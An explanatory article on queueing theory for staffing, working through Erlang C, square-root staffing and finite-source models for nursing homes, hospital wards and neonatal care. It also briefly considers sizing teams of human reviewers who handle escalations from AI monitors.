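# Queueing models for staffing alarm response, and whether they fit human review of flagged AI outputs

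## How queueing models size a team that answers alarms

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting for service. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed it in the early twentieth century to work out how much capacity Denmark's telephone system needed. Planners have since used it to staff call centres, police patrols, ambulance services and, less often, hospitals. With a few averages, they can estimate how long people will wait and therefore how many staff are needed. The method suits the staffing of nurses who answer patients' calls, and some authors have recently applied the same formulas to people who check what AI systems produce or ask permission to do.

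### An alarm desk as a queue

A queueing model can describe a desk where a few people answer alarms. If someone is free when an alarm arrives, that person takes it at once; otherwise it waits. The alarm leaves once someone has dealt with it. Textbooks call the alarm a customer and the person a server, but neither word is meant literally. Green's *Queueing Analysis in Healthcare*, for example, treats X-ray images waiting for a radiologist as customers, and hospital beds that patients are waiting for as servers.

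If the desk receives alarms at a rate of λ = 30 an hour and each has a service time, 1/μ, of four minutes, one person can finish μ = 15 alarms an hour. Multiplying the arrival rate by the service time gives the offered load, a = λ/μ = 2, which is the average number of people the alarms would keep busy if someone were always free to take each one. Dividing the load by the number of people on duty, c, gives the utilisation, ρ = a/c, which is the share of their time spent on alarms. With three people on duty, utilisation is 67 percent.

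The offered load is a case of Little's law: the average number of things in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays. The law holds for any queue that does not keep growing, whatever the pattern of arrivals. It applies to the waiting line as well as to the staff. If alarms at this desk wait two minutes on average, then an average of one alarm is waiting (30 an hour times a thirtieth of an hour). A manager can therefore work out the average wait from the average backlog and the arrival rate, without timing individual alarms.

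The inputs to these models can be hard to get. Service time has to include all the work an alarm causes. Green points out that for an emergency department doctor, this includes test results, phone calls and charting as well as time at the bedside. Hospitals often record arrivals but not service times. They may also fail to count patients who gave up waiting and left, in which case the model will recommend too few staff.

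The desk usually promises a service level, which is the share of alarms that somebody starts on within a stated time. Call centres often aim for 80 percent within 20 seconds, and Moeke and Bekker (2020), in *Capacity Planning in Healthcare*, use 80 percent within 10 minutes for nursing homes. They prefer such a target to an average because an average can hide long waits. For example, three clients who wait 19, 4 and 1 minutes wait 8 minutes on average. For alarms, the stated time should come from the response window, the time within which a human answer can still prevent or undo the harm. The service level covers only the wait before somebody starts, so if the harm stops only when the work is finished, the wait and the service time together have to fit inside the window.

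### The Erlang C formula

The standard model for such a desk is the M/M/c queue, or Erlang C model. Its central result is the chance that an arriving alarm has to wait, and a short argument leads to it. Over a long period, the desk must go from k alarms to k + 1 as often as it goes back. It goes up at rate λ and comes down at rate (k + 1)μ, because k + 1 people are then working. So the time with k + 1 alarms present is a/(k + 1) times the time with k. Once all c people are busy, extra alarms no longer bring extra hands, and each further alarm in the line multiplies the time by ρ instead. Adding up the two groups of states gives

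S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!  (somebody is free)

X = aᶜ / (c! (1 − ρ))  (everybody is busy)

C = X / (S + X)

*A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula* (D'Auria, 2011) uses this compact form. C is the share of time when everybody is busy. Because alarms arrive at random, it is also the share of alarms that arrive when everybody is busy.

The waits follow from C. While everybody is busy, the team finishes cμ alarms an hour and λ new ones arrive, so the margin by which it gains on the queue is cμ − λ. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, a survey of research on the subject, give the two results that planners use most:

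mean wait = C / (cμ − λ)

share of alarms that wait longer than t = C · exp(−(cμ − λ)t)

When three people staff the desk that gets 30 alarms an hour, each taking four minutes to handle, S = 5 and X = 4, so C = 4/9. The table compares three team sizes.

| People on duty | Utilisation | Alarms that wait | Mean wait | Answered within 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 1 min 47 s | 73% |
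| 4 | 50% | 17% | 21 s | 94% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 5 s | 99% |

If the target is to answer 90 percent of alarms within two minutes, the desk needs four people, although the work would fill the time of only two. A planner finds this number by raising c, the number of people on the desk, until the target is met.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

The formula is exact for a desk that meets seven conditions. Alarms arrive at random and independently of one another. They arrive at a constant rate that the planner knows. Service times follow an exponential distribution. Anyone on the staff can take any alarm, and all work at the same speed. They take alarms in order of arrival. No alarm leaves before someone has dealt with it. The desk has run this way long enough to reach a steady state, in which the probability of having a given number of alarms at the desk no longer changes over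 time.

Random, independent arrivals form a Poisson process. A simple test for one is to count the arrivals in many equal periods and check that the variance of the counts is close to their mean. According to Green, emergency calls and unscheduled hospital admissions fit well, but major accidents and flu outbreaks do not, because one cause brings in many patients. Green thinks these events are rare enough to ignore in ordinary planning for emergency departments. That would be a poor assumption for a desk where bursts (many arrivals close together with a shared cause) make up much of the work.

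The arrival rate is rarely constant over a whole day, so analysts usually divide the day into short periods and apply the formula to each as if it were independent of the others. This works when the queue settles quickly relative to the length of the period, but it works badly when service times reach about half an hour, because congestion then peaks noticeably later than arrivals do. Green describes a New York emergency department where the analysts corrected for this delay by shifting the arrival curve by one average service time. Using the model, they recommended raising weekday staffing from 55 to 58 physician-hours and moving some hours from the middle of the night to earlier in the day. The department could follow only part of this advice, but waits still fell and fewer patients left without seeing a doctor.

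The formula assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, which is an odd description of work. Short jobs are the most common, a few are very long, and an alarm that has already taken ten minutes is expected to need as much more time as one that somebody has just picked up. In practice, the spread of service times matters most. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the formula works well when real service times come close to that, even if their distribution has a different shape. When they don't, Gans and colleagues approximate the wait for small and moderate teams that are busy most of the time by multiplying the formula's mean wait by (1 + v²)/2, where v is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. This halves the wait when all jobs take the same time and makes it two and a half times as long when the standard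 deviation is twice the mean.

Real staff also work at different speeds, and newcomers take longer. They don't always take cases in order of arrival. Emergency departments, for example, sort patients by urgency, and some queueing models include priority classes to represent this. If urgency is unrelated to how long a case takes, and staff finish each case before starting another, sorting makes urgent cases wait less and the others wait longer, while the average wait stays the same.

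Two models related to Erlang C drop its assumption that no alarm leaves the queue unanswered. In the Erlang loss model, or Erlang B, there is no queue, and an alarm that arrives when everybody is busy is lost. In the model with abandonment, or Erlang A, alarms wait, but each leaves the queue if nobody answers it within a random time limit. Allowing for abandonment can change the predictions greatly. Gans and colleagues examined a busy half-hour at a health insurer's call centre with 223 agents on duty. Under Erlang C, the agents would have had to work more than 100 percent of the time, and even with two more agents the predicted mean wait was close to seven minutes, about ten times too long. The centre coped because a few callers hung up. Hang-ups relieve a call centre's queue, but an alarm may leave the queue because its response window has closed. A model with abandonment can therefore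 show a stable queue while the team is failing to answer alarms in time.

These models depend on many conditions, but there is no long record of checks against real desks. *A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning* (Koole and Li, 2023) reports that most call centres still use Erlang C, and that the first attempt to validate the Erlang models against the service levels centres actually achieved dates from 2020. That attempt found that short unscheduled breaks, which none of the formulas include, had a huge effect. Koole and Li also warn that a centre staffed exactly to its target by these methods will miss that target on roughly half of all days, because the model predicts an average.

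### Why waits explode near full use

The main lesson of the theory is that waits rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100 percent, and the case of one person shows this most clearly. With c = 1, the chance of waiting is ρ and the mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) service times. An alarm therefore waits an average of one service time at 50 percent utilisation, four at 80 percent, nine at 90 percent and nineteen at 95 percent.

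A person can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new alarms. Suppose ten alarms have piled up by chance. A person at 50 percent utilisation finishes two alarms for each new one and clears the pile in about 20 service times. At 95 percent, 95 new alarms arrive for every 100 finished, and clearing the same pile takes about 200 service times. Another cluster is likely to arrive long before then. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because nobody can answer alarms in advance.

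Green calls the point where the curve turns sharply upward its elbow. More variable arrivals or service times move the elbow to a lower utilisation, and a larger team moves it closer to 100 percent. In data that Gans and colleagues reproduce from 3,867 hours at a fairly small call centre, average waits rise with utilisation much as the formula predicts.

This is also why a small forecasting error can lengthen waits so much. Gans and colleagues note that if a team plans for 95 percent utilisation and 5 percent more work arrives than expected, utilisation rises to 99.75 percent. For a single person, the formula then gives a mean wait of 399 service times instead of 19. No real desk would stay at that load long enough for the mean wait to get that high, but its queue would grow while the extra work lasted.

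### Pooling and the square-root rule

Larger teams can run closer to full utilisation because they share one queue. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compare a set of people who each have their own queue with the same people serving a common one. With separate queues, one person can sit idle while alarms wait for a colleague, which a common queue prevents. If ten people are each busy 80 percent of the time in every arrangement, alarms wait an average of four service times with separate queues, 1.8 if each pair shares a queue, and 0.2 if all ten share one.

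The square-root staffing rule puts this into a form that fits on the back of an envelope:

c = a + β√a

The first term covers the average load, and the second adds a margin for random variation. If staff were unlimited, the number busy at any moment would vary around a with a standard deviation of √a, so β sets how many standard deviations of extra load the team can absorb. With a load of 100 and β = 1, the rule gives 110 people, at 91 percent utilisation. About 24 percent of alarms then have to wait by the exact formula (22 percent by the large-team approximation behind the rule), and those alarms wait a tenth of a service time on average. With 105 people, about half would wait. Quadrupling the load only doubles the margin, so a load of 400 needs 420 people.

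A fixed ratio of staff to work is therefore a bad way to plan. Staffing 10 percent above the load means 11 people for a load of 10, 110 for 100 and 1,100 for 1,000. Utilisation is 91 percent in all three cases, but the share of alarms that wait falls from 68 percent to 24 percent to about 0.1 percent. Green found the same mistake in hospital planning. In 1997, 117 of 148 maternity units in New York State had too many beds by a professional guideline of 75 percent occupancy, but 59 had too few to ensure that at most 1 percent of patients would wait for a bed. A unit needed at least 67 beds to meet both standards, and only three were that large.

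The Copenhagen Telephone Company was using square-root rules by 1913, before the theory that explains them was developed. In the tests that Gans and colleagues cite, the rule rarely missed the best staffing level by more than one person. But one person makes a large difference on a small team. With a load of 2 and β = 1, the rule gives 3.4 people. Three people would answer 73 percent of alarms within two minutes, and four would answer 94 percent, so a team of that size should use the exact formula.

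Pooling also has a drawback, since everyone in the pool must be able to handle any case that arrives. Specialised hospital wards may give better care, and Green lists shorter stays and fewer adverse events among their possible benefits. Koole and Li observe that having only a few staff with several skills can bring most of the gain from pooling.

### The same outline in AI review

A team that reviews the work of AI systems has a queue with the same structure. An automated monitor, often itself an AI model, checks what a system writes or does and flags anything that may need attention. An automated process settles some flags by itself. Passing a flag to a human is called an escalation, as is a system's own request for permission to act. A human reviewer reads each escalated case and decides, for instance, to let the action go ahead, block it or shut the system down. Cases wait until a reviewer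 is free.

Each quantity from the alarm desk has a counterpart in human review of flagged AI outputs. The arrival rate is the number of escalations an hour, which depends partly on how sensitive the developers have made the monitor. The service time is how long a reviewer needs to understand a case and decide. The response window may be days for an offensive post, or less than a second for an agent that is about to delete a database. Given these numbers and a target, Erlang C can calculate a team size for reviewers just as it does for nurses. But flags can come in bursts, and review times can change with each new model, so the formulas may not give the right number of people.

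## Night calls in a nursing home

Nursing home residents need help at unpredictable times during the night. A resident who has to get to the toilet presses a call button and waits until one of the few carers on duty is free. In *Care on demand in nursing homes*, van Eeden, Moeke and Bekker (2016) used call-button data from a Belgian nursing home to build a queueing model that managers can use to work out how many carers a given service level requires. They knew of no earlier quantitative model of on-demand care in nursing homes. For this home, they proposed a target, known as 80/10, that at least 80 percent of residents receive care within 10 minutes of pressing the button.

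### What a call-button log records

Moeke and Bekker describe the logging system in some nursing homes. A central database records every press of a call button. Carers also swipe key cards at a keypad when they enter or leave a resident's room, and the system stores the time and place.

These records supply what a queueing model needs. The number of presses an hour is the arrival rate, and the time between a carer's entry and exit is the service time. The time between the press and the entry is the wait, which a planner can compare with the formula's prediction. Many homes keep no record of unscheduled care. Moeke and Bekker say that managers there can only estimate these numbers and adjust them from practical experience.

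Based on the Belgian study, Moeke and Bekker assume that an unscheduled task takes three minutes on average. They also report that the study showed that the Erlang C model applies to night staffing.

Even a complete log may not show why a resident waited. Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, observed staff responding to calls and found that nursing assistants took more than five minutes about half the time. In 15 of 201 instances, residents got out of their bed or chair and went to the door to ask for help. Staff had so many alarms that they sometimes ignored the call bell. Erlang C assumes that a free carer responds at once. A long wait in a log could mean that every carer was busy, in which case adding a carer would help, or that a free carer did not respond, in which case it might not.

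### Scheduled and unscheduled care

Moeke and Bekker divide capacity planning into four steps borrowed from call centres. First, the manager forecasts the workload over the day. Second, the manager works out how many carers each period needs, and third, turns those numbers into shifts with start and end times. Fourth, the manager assigns people to the shifts and, if the home wants this, tasks to people. A queueing formula does only the second step, and its result can be no more accurate than the forecast it uses.

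The right method for that step depends on the kind of care. Some care, such as giving medicine or helping someone out of bed, is scheduled, because residents can say in advance when they want it. Other care, such as help with going to the toilet, is mostly unscheduled. If all care were scheduled and staffing could follow the workload exactly, carers could be constantly busy without keeping anyone waiting. Unscheduled care almost always requires spare capacity.

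The morning peak is mostly scheduled care. Most residents wake between 7:00 and 10:00 and need help getting up and washing. Erlang C would treat their requests as random arrivals, although the home knows who will need help and roughly when. It also assumes a steady state, which the queue doesn't reach during a short peak of long tasks. And it can't represent a carer starting a task early to avoid a delay later.

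For this kind of demand, planners can track the backlog directly:

qₜ₊₁ = max(qₜ + Lₜ − cₜ, 0)

Here qₜ is the unfinished work at the start of interval t, Lₜ is the new work that falls due during it, and cₜ is the work the carers on duty can do. Two carers can do 10 minutes of work in a five-minute interval. If 20 minutes of work falls due, 10 minutes carry over to the next interval. A computer then looks for the shifts that minimize the total backlog over the day.

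Moeke and Bekker illustrate this with a department of 12 residents and four two-hour shifts to cover the morning. If two carers work from 6:30 to 8:30 and two from 8:30 to 10:30, the first pair is busy only 40 percent of the time. The second pair has 20 minutes more work than it can finish, and residents wait a total of 90 minutes. Starting one of the early shifts at 8:00 instead cuts the total wait to 35 minutes, and the carers finish all the work by 10:30. If the computer also assigns tasks to carers and may schedule some tasks early, the total wait falls to 5 minutes.

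The gains also appear with data from real departments. In *Keeping pace with the ebbs and flows in daily nursing home operations*, Bekker, Moeke and Schmidt (2019) used this approach to plan shifts for three departments of a Dutch nursing home. According to Moeke and Bekker, the highest average waits in the morning rush fell from 35, 45 and 35 minutes to about 12, 15 and 8. The improved waits are calculated, so they don't account for disruptions to the plan on a real morning.

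High utilisation causes long waits even when nothing is random. In *A three-step framework for capacity planning in a nursing home context*, Dieleman, Buitink and colleagues (2022) planned the daytime care of 18 residents, who needed 105 tasks a day averaging about 14 minutes each. With carers busy 70 percent of the time, residents waited an average of a little over three minutes per task under the best plan. Cutting staff hours until utilisation reached 84 percent raised the average wait to about 17 minutes, and carers worked a total of three and a half hours of overtime. Waits grew because the workload was uneven. Few tasks fell in the early afternoon, so the plan put nobody on duty between 13:30 and 16:30, but carers in the busier hours still could not keep up with the peaks.

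### Two carers and three-minute calls

Moeke and Bekker work through a night-time case in which two carers answer calls that take three minutes on average and keep them busy 80 percent of the time. Each carer can finish 20 calls an hour, so the pair can finish 40, and 80 percent utilisation means 32 calls an hour, which is an offered load of 1.6.

In the Erlang C formula, S = 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and X = 1.6² / (2 × 0.2) = 6.4. The chance that a call has to wait is therefore 6.4/9, or 71 percent. The pair gains on the queue at a rate of 40 − 32 = 8 calls an hour, and ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the share of calls that wait longer than that is

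0.711 × exp(−8/6) = 0.187

This is the "about 20%" that Moeke and Bekker report. The table shows what happens if the home adds a carer or if residents call 20 percent more often.

| Carers | Calls an hour | Utilisation | Calls that wait | Mean wait | Wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 80% | 71% | 5 min 20 s | 19% |
| 3 | 32 | 53% | 27% | 35 s | 0.3% |
| 2 | 38.4 | 96% | 94% | 35 min | 72% |

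A third carer almost eliminates long waits. When calls rise by 20 percent, two carers go from just meeting the 80/10 target to missing it badly, because their spare capacity shrinks from 8 calls an hour to 1.6. The last row describes the long run, though, and a night that began with no one waiting would end before the queue built up to that level.

Thirty-two calls an hour would also be an extremely busy night, with 256 calls in eight hours. With ten calls an hour, a single carer would reach 91 percent of residents within ten minutes. The formula is based only on waiting times, so the home might still want a second carer for other reasons, such as helping to lift residents who need two people.

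### Why 80 percent within 10 minutes

Van Eeden and colleagues based the 80/10 target on numerical experiments. In Moeke and Bekker's example, two carers can just meet the target while calls take up 80 percent of their time, and waits rise steeply beyond that point, which suggests why the level is attractive. They think this is a reasonable choice, but describe it as a managerial trade-off that depends heavily on the budget. They add that a home could also use the queueing results to set its budget.

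A target chosen this way reflects what a home can achieve with the staff it can afford, but it doesn't show that ten minutes is safe. A resident who has fallen may press the same button as one who wants a glass of water, but needs help much sooner. The target also puts no limit on the longest waits. In the two-carer example, 5 percent of calls, or about 13 in an eight-hour night, go unanswered for more than 20 minutes.

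Moeke and Bekker also mention a stricter target of 95 percent of calls within ten minutes. Two carers could meet it with up to 26 calls an hour, compared with 32 under the 80/10 target. At 32 calls an hour, the home would need a third carer, and with three it would reach 99.7 percent.

Pooling helps here too. Under 80/10, one carer can handle about 13 calls an hour, two can handle 32 and three can handle 52. Two separate units with one carer each could take 26 calls an hour between them, six fewer than if the carers shared the work. Moeke and Bekker warn policymakers about this because of the trend towards small living units.

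### Why the model suits night calls

Besides the log, the model benefits from short tasks. All its waits scale with the service time, so at the same 80 percent utilisation, two carers with 15-minute tasks would keep residents waiting almost 27 minutes on average instead of just over five, and the queue would take five times as long to settle after a change. The tasks are also similar enough for carers to share. Dieleman and colleagues list help with going to the toilet among the tasks of less qualified carers, and more qualified carers can do it too. But during the day, some work, such as giving medication, has to wait for a carer with the right qualification.

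Another advantage is that the callers are largely the same people from one night to the next, so past calls are a fair guide to future ones. Moeke and Bekker note that unscheduled demand is usually steadier over the day than scheduled demand. (The residents are also a limited group, and someone already waiting is unlikely to place a second call, which finite-source models take into account.)

Even so, the arrival rate is not constant. *On the performance of small-scale living facilities in nursing homes* (Moeke, van de Geer and colleagues, 2016) simulates small living units and represents unscheduled care with a Poisson–Gamma mixture. The rate of the Poisson process itself varies at random, so the number of requests varies more than it would at a fixed rate. Suppose that half of all nights are 10 percent busier than the two-carer example and half are 10 percent quieter. Erlang C then predicts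 that 37 percent of calls wait over ten minutes on the busy nights and 9 percent on the quiet ones. Over all nights, 25 percent of calls wait that long, although the average rate is still 32 calls an hour. A home that planned from the average would miss a target it expected to meet.

The staff also have little control over how many calls come in. Residents call when they want something, so a manager can't reduce the number of calls by raising a threshold, as the developers of an automated monitor can. The forecast can therefore treat demand as given. Staff have more control during the day. Moeke and Bekker describe a department where many residents needed the toilet at about 17:00 because the staff served tea at 16:00. Because these calls had a common cause, the staff could have spread them out by changing the tea round, whereas adding carers at 17:00 would have been expensive.

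### Walking time and shrinkage

The formula assumes a carer is available as soon as the previous task ends, but the carer still has to walk to the next room. Key-card logs that time only the visit leave out this walk, so a planner who takes the service time from them has to add the walking time.

Studies of nursing homes often give walking little weight. Dieleman and colleagues did not try to minimise travel time in their plan, because distances are much shorter than in home care, where carers travel between clients' houses. Moeke, van de Geer and colleagues varied travel time in their simulation, but they advised letting carers work more flexibly, putting more residents in each unit and matching staffing to the time of day.

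For daytime care this makes sense, since half a minute of walking adds only about 3 percent to a 14-minute task, but it adds 17 percent to a three-minute call. If the three minutes in the two-carer example cover only the time in the room, half a minute of walking per call raises utilisation from 80 to 93 percent. The share of calls that wait over ten minutes before a carer sets out then rises from 19 to 62 percent. With a full minute of walking, the offered load exceeds the two carers' capacity and the queue keeps growing. A busy night team should therefore measure its walking time before relying on the formula.

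The other correction is for shrinkage, the share of paid time when staff are unavailable because of holidays, illness, training, meetings or breaks. Moeke and Bekker cite a finding that shrinkage of 40 percent is not exceptional in call centres. At that rate, a home that needs two carers available must pay for 2/0.6 = 3.3 carers. Adding 40 percent to two would give 2.8 carers, of whom only 1.7 would be available on average.

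Moeke and Bekker also leave administrative work out of their measure of utilisation. Their two carers could therefore answer a call during the 20 percent of time they have free, and a carer who cannot interrupt paperwork does not count as free.

Planners can allow for holidays and training when they draw up the roster, but a break during the night halves a two-person team. Calls arrive at 32 an hour and the remaining carer can finish only 20, so a half-hour break adds about six calls to the queue. After the break, the pair needs about 45 minutes to clear them.

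## Hospital wards, where the patients being treated generate the calls

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many people are waiting. On a hospital ward, nearly all calls come from the few dozen patients in its beds, and a patient who is waiting for a nurse doesn't call again. Queueing researchers have built models that account for this and used them to criticise fixed nurse-to-patient ratios, a common way of staffing wards. A 1999 California law set a minimum of one nurse to six patients on general medical and surgical wards, and Yankovic and Green (2011), in *Identifying Good Nursing Levels*, report that other states were considering similar rules.

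### Why a ward's load limits itself

A queue whose calls come from a small fixed group is a finite-source queue. Suppose a ward has n patients and c nurses. A patient who needs nothing at the moment calls at an average rate γ, and care takes 1/μ on average. When k patients are waiting or in care, only the others can call:

arrival rate = (n − k)γ

Patients who are already waiting or in care don't make new calls, so calls arrive more slowly as the queue gets longer. Suppose a ward has 12 patients, and each calls about once an hour when neither waiting nor in care. Calls arrive at about 12 an hour when nobody needs a nurse, and at about six an hour when six patients are waiting or in care.

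Under Erlang C, 12 calls an hour would keep two nurses busy 100 percent of the time, and the queue would grow without limit. In the finite-source model, the same two nurses are busy 78 percent of the time and the average wait is seven minutes. Even with one nurse, the ward would reach a steady state, but half the patients would be waiting or in care at any moment and the average wait would be 51 minutes.

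This stability comes at the patients' expense. The same 12 patients make 10.1 calls an hour if the ward has three nurses, 9.4 if it has two and 5.9 if it has one. A manager who judged need by counting calls would conclude that the worst-staffed ward needed the fewest nurses. (AI agents that stop work while they wait for a human answer would limit a reviewer's load in the same way.)

In Erlang C, the share of calls that wait equals the share of time when all staff are busy. On a ward, the share of calls that wait is smaller, because fewer calls come in when the nurses are busy and more patients are already in the queue. With two nurses for 12 patients, both nurses are busy 67 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of calls wait.

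To get the second number, note that a patient who calls can find only the other 11 in the queue. The balance argument behind Erlang C then works for a ward of 11:

time with k + 1 in need = time with k in need × (11 − k)γ / (mμ)

Here m is the number of nurses working when k + 1 patients need one, so it is never more than two. If the state in which nobody needs a nurse has a weight of 1, the state with one patient in need has a weight of 11/6, or 1.83, and the weights of the states with two or more add up to 4.24. A new caller has to wait if two or more patients already need a nurse, so the share of new callers who wait is 4.24/7.07, or 60 percent.

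### One ratio on wards of different sizes

De Véricourt and Jennings (2011), in *Nurse Staffing in Medical Units*, used this model to study the effect of a fixed ratio. They judged a ward by its probability of excessive delay, which is the share of calls that wait longer than a stated time. They concluded that a fixed ratio cannot give the same quality of service on large and small wards. Their earlier paper, *Dimensioning Large-Scale Membership Services* (2008), proposed the same kind of model for any service with a fixed group of clients, such as repairs under warranty.

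The table applies the model to the patients in the example, always with one nurse to six patients.

| Patients | Nurses | Utilisation | Calls that wait | Mean wait | Wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 74% | 64% | 11 min 37 s | 39% |
| 12 | 2 | 78% | 60% | 6 min 58 s | 27% |
| 24 | 4 | 81% | 54% | 3 min 57 s | 14% |
| 48 | 8 | 83% | 46% | 2 min 4 s | 5% |

The share of calls that wait at all falls fairly slowly as the ward grows, from 60 percent with 12 patients to 54 percent with 24, but the share with long waits falls much faster. A patient on the 12-bed ward is almost six times as likely to wait over ten minutes as a patient on the 48-bed ward, although both wards comply with the same nurse-to-patient ratio. De Véricourt and Jennings found that this pattern holds in general, and that the inconsistency between small and large units gets worse as the time threshold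 rises and as the target gets stricter. They also found that ratios typically give small units too few nurses and large ones too many.

Their remedy is a version of the square-root rule:

c = rn + β√n

The first term is a ratio based on r, the share of time a patient would spend in care if a nurse always came at once, which is 10/70 or one seventh in the example. The second term is the usual safety margin. If the hospital wants at most 30 percent of calls to wait, the large-ward formula gives a β of about 0.27, and rounding up gives 3 nurses for 12 patients, 5 for 24 and 9 for 48. The exact model gives the same three numbers, which are nurse-to-patient ratios of 1:4, 1:4.8 and 1:5.3.

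If the target allows a wait of T, the ratio in the first term changes too, because a patient who waits is not generating calls. With T at ten minutes, a patient's full cycle is 60 minutes without need, 10 of waiting and 10 of care, so the ratio falls from one seventh to one eighth. A very large ward can therefore meet its target with fewer nurses than its nominal load, which de Véricourt and Jennings call a "super" pooling effect in the working paper *Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospital staffing* (2008). This saving should be treated with some suspicion, because a ward staffed this way would keep nearly every caller waiting, many for close to the full ten minutes.

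The model assumes that patients are identical and that care times are exponentially distributed. De Véricourt and Jennings relaxed both assumptions in simulations, and let care time depend on how long the patient had waited. They report that their results still held.

### Beds that empty and fill

Assuming a constant number of patients on a ward is a simplification, because patients come and go during a shift and each arrival or departure makes work for a nurse. The nurse settles new patients in bed, sets up their monitors and intravenous lines and takes their vital signs, and handles instructions, prescriptions and forms when patients leave. Yankovic and Green added admissions and discharges, and the work they create, to the finite-source model in a project with the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York.

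Their model has two linked queues, one for beds and one for nurses. It tracks how many patients have a bed or are waiting for one, and how many are with a nurse or waiting for one. The number of occupied beds sets the rate of calls. When every nurse is busy, new patients can't settle in and most patients who are ready to leave can't go, so a shortage of nurses keeps beds full.

The hospital did not track patients' requests or how long nursing tasks took, so Yankovic and Green took these inputs from the few published studies they found: 0.4 requests an hour from each patient and 15 minutes a task. They then compared the model with a more detailed simulation, in which only a patient's own nurse could handle the discharge and beds needed cleaning between patients. They tested 216 combinations of ward size, occupancy, length of stay and other settings. The model's recommended number of nurses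 missed the target by more than a tenth in only five of them, and in another 8 percent, one nurse fewer would have been enough. This is good evidence that the model's simplifications do little harm. It is weaker evidence that the model fits real wards, because the simulation also assumes random arrivals and uses most of the same borrowed inputs.

The next table compares the number of nurses the model recommends with the number a 1:6 ratio would require if every bed were occupied. The wards are planned to be 75 percent full, with an average stay of 4.5 days.

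| Beds | At most 10% of calls wait | At most 5% of calls wait | 1:6 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 40 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

For average patients, the ratio gives one nurse too few to meet the stricter target on the small ward, the right number on the middle one and one too many on the large one. It does worse when a unit differs from the average in several ways at once. On a 30-bed unit with short stays and 0.45 requests an hour from each patient, five nurses satisfy the ratio, but once planned occupancy exceeds 70 percent they miss even the looser target, which six nurses would meet.

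The call rate matters as much as the size of the ward. On the 40-bed unit, roughly 10 percent more requests is enough to require another nurse under either target. Yankovic and Green take this as a reason to staff by patients' needs. It also makes the model's staffing estimates less reliable, because the request rate came from a single study of another ward and could easily be wrong by that much.

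Yankovic and Green also offer a simpler approximation with one queue. It fixes the number of occupied beds at its average, has the patients in those beds generate calls as in the finite-source model, and adds a steady stream of admissions from outside. Its results are close to those of the full model in their base case.

The link between the two queues matters most for the emergency department, where patients wait for a bed on the ward. With seven nurses for 40 beds and actual occupancy at 90 percent, only about 5 percent of patients' calls wait, but an average of six patients are waiting for a bed, two more than an ordinary Erlang C model of the beds predicts. So a ward can meet its target for answering calls while its nurses hold up patients elsewhere in the hospital.

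### Timing care for newborns

In neonatal intensive care, the same number of patients can need much more care on one shift than on the next. In *The potential of patient-based nurse staffing*, Sülz, Fügener and colleagues (2024) studied when one more nurse would help most in a German unit with 11 regular beds. Five nurses worked the early shift, five the late shift and four the night shift.

No hospital system held the data the researchers needed. On 84 days in 2015, nurses trained for the study followed randomly chosen colleagues in ten-minute intervals, for a total of 155 hours, and logged each activity on a tablet. Many care events began before an interval or ended after it, so the researchers counted events by averaging the number of starts and the number of ends observed. In early shifts, for example, the observers saw 131 starts and 117 ends of care for infants on nasal CPAP, a gentle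 form of breathing support, which gave 124 events. Dividing the 1,051 minutes of observed care by 124 gave an average of 8.5 minutes per event.

They did this for three shifts and four levels of breathing support. An infant needed care between 0.8 and 2.3 times an hour, and an event lasted between 6 and 30 minutes on average. Breathing support is convenient for sorting patients because staff can see it at a glance before the shift, and it changes as an infant gets better or worse.

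Sülz and colleagues added up the call rates of all the infants present and used the total in the plain Erlang C formula to get the mean wait, which they call the time until care arrives. They place each additional nurse where this time falls most. For a unit with three infants on mechanical ventilation and eight on nasal CPAP, their figures give an offered load of 3.1 nurses in the early shift. The average wait is 6 minutes with four nurses, 80 seconds with five and 22 seconds with six. In the late shift, the same infants produce a load of 2.7, and a sixth nurse cuts the wait from 38 seconds to 10. Adding a sixth nurse therefore shortens the average wait about twice as much in the early shift as in the late shift.

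The unit's existing staffing gave an average of 1.15 minutes across the likely mixes of patients. Adding a sixth nurse to the early shift would have cut this by 41 percent, and removing one from the late shift would have raised it by 61 percent. If the unit matched staffing to the patients present, it could keep the same average with 3 percent fewer nursing hours, or cut the average by 18 percent with the same hours. Moving at most one nurse in or out of a shift achieved almost all of the gain.

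Eighteen percent of 1.15 minutes is 12 seconds, which would be hard to notice. Sülz and colleagues argue that flexible staffing is valuable because it avoids the rare shifts with extremely long waits, which is the better argument for it. Flexible staffing still beat fixed staffing when the forecast was always wrong by one patient. It did worse than fixed staffing only when the number of patients was wrong by one half of the time and the type of breathing support was potentially wrong for eight or more infants.

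The waits are less certain because nobody timed them. The observers recorded the care that nurses gave, and the waits before it were calculated with the formula. With so few infants, the choice of formula also matters. A finite-source model, which assumes that infants who are waiting or receiving care generate no further events, gives an average wait of roughly 24 seconds instead of 80 for the early-shift example with five nurses. But an infant waiting to be fed can stop breathing, so the true average may be between the two.

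### Patients who return for more care

Emergency departments need another model because their patients arrive from outside but then need staff several times. A doctor examines a patient, sends them for tests and sees them again when the results are back. *Erlang-R* (Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum, 2014) models this as a loop, with the R standing for "reentrant". Each time they see staff, patients then either leave the department, with probability 1 − p, or return after an average delay of 1/δ, with probability p.

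In an Israeli emergency department, a doctor's visit takes 9 minutes, the gap between visits is about 28 minutes, and p, the probability that a patient needs another visit, is 0.76. The average patient therefore sees a doctor 4.2 times, for a total of 37 minutes of work spread over about two hours. If patients arrive at a constant rate, this spread doesn't affect staffing, and a planner can use Erlang C and count every visit as an arrival. If arrivals surge in the morning, much of the work comes later, and a planner who counts all 37 minutes at the patient's arrival will schedule doctors too early.

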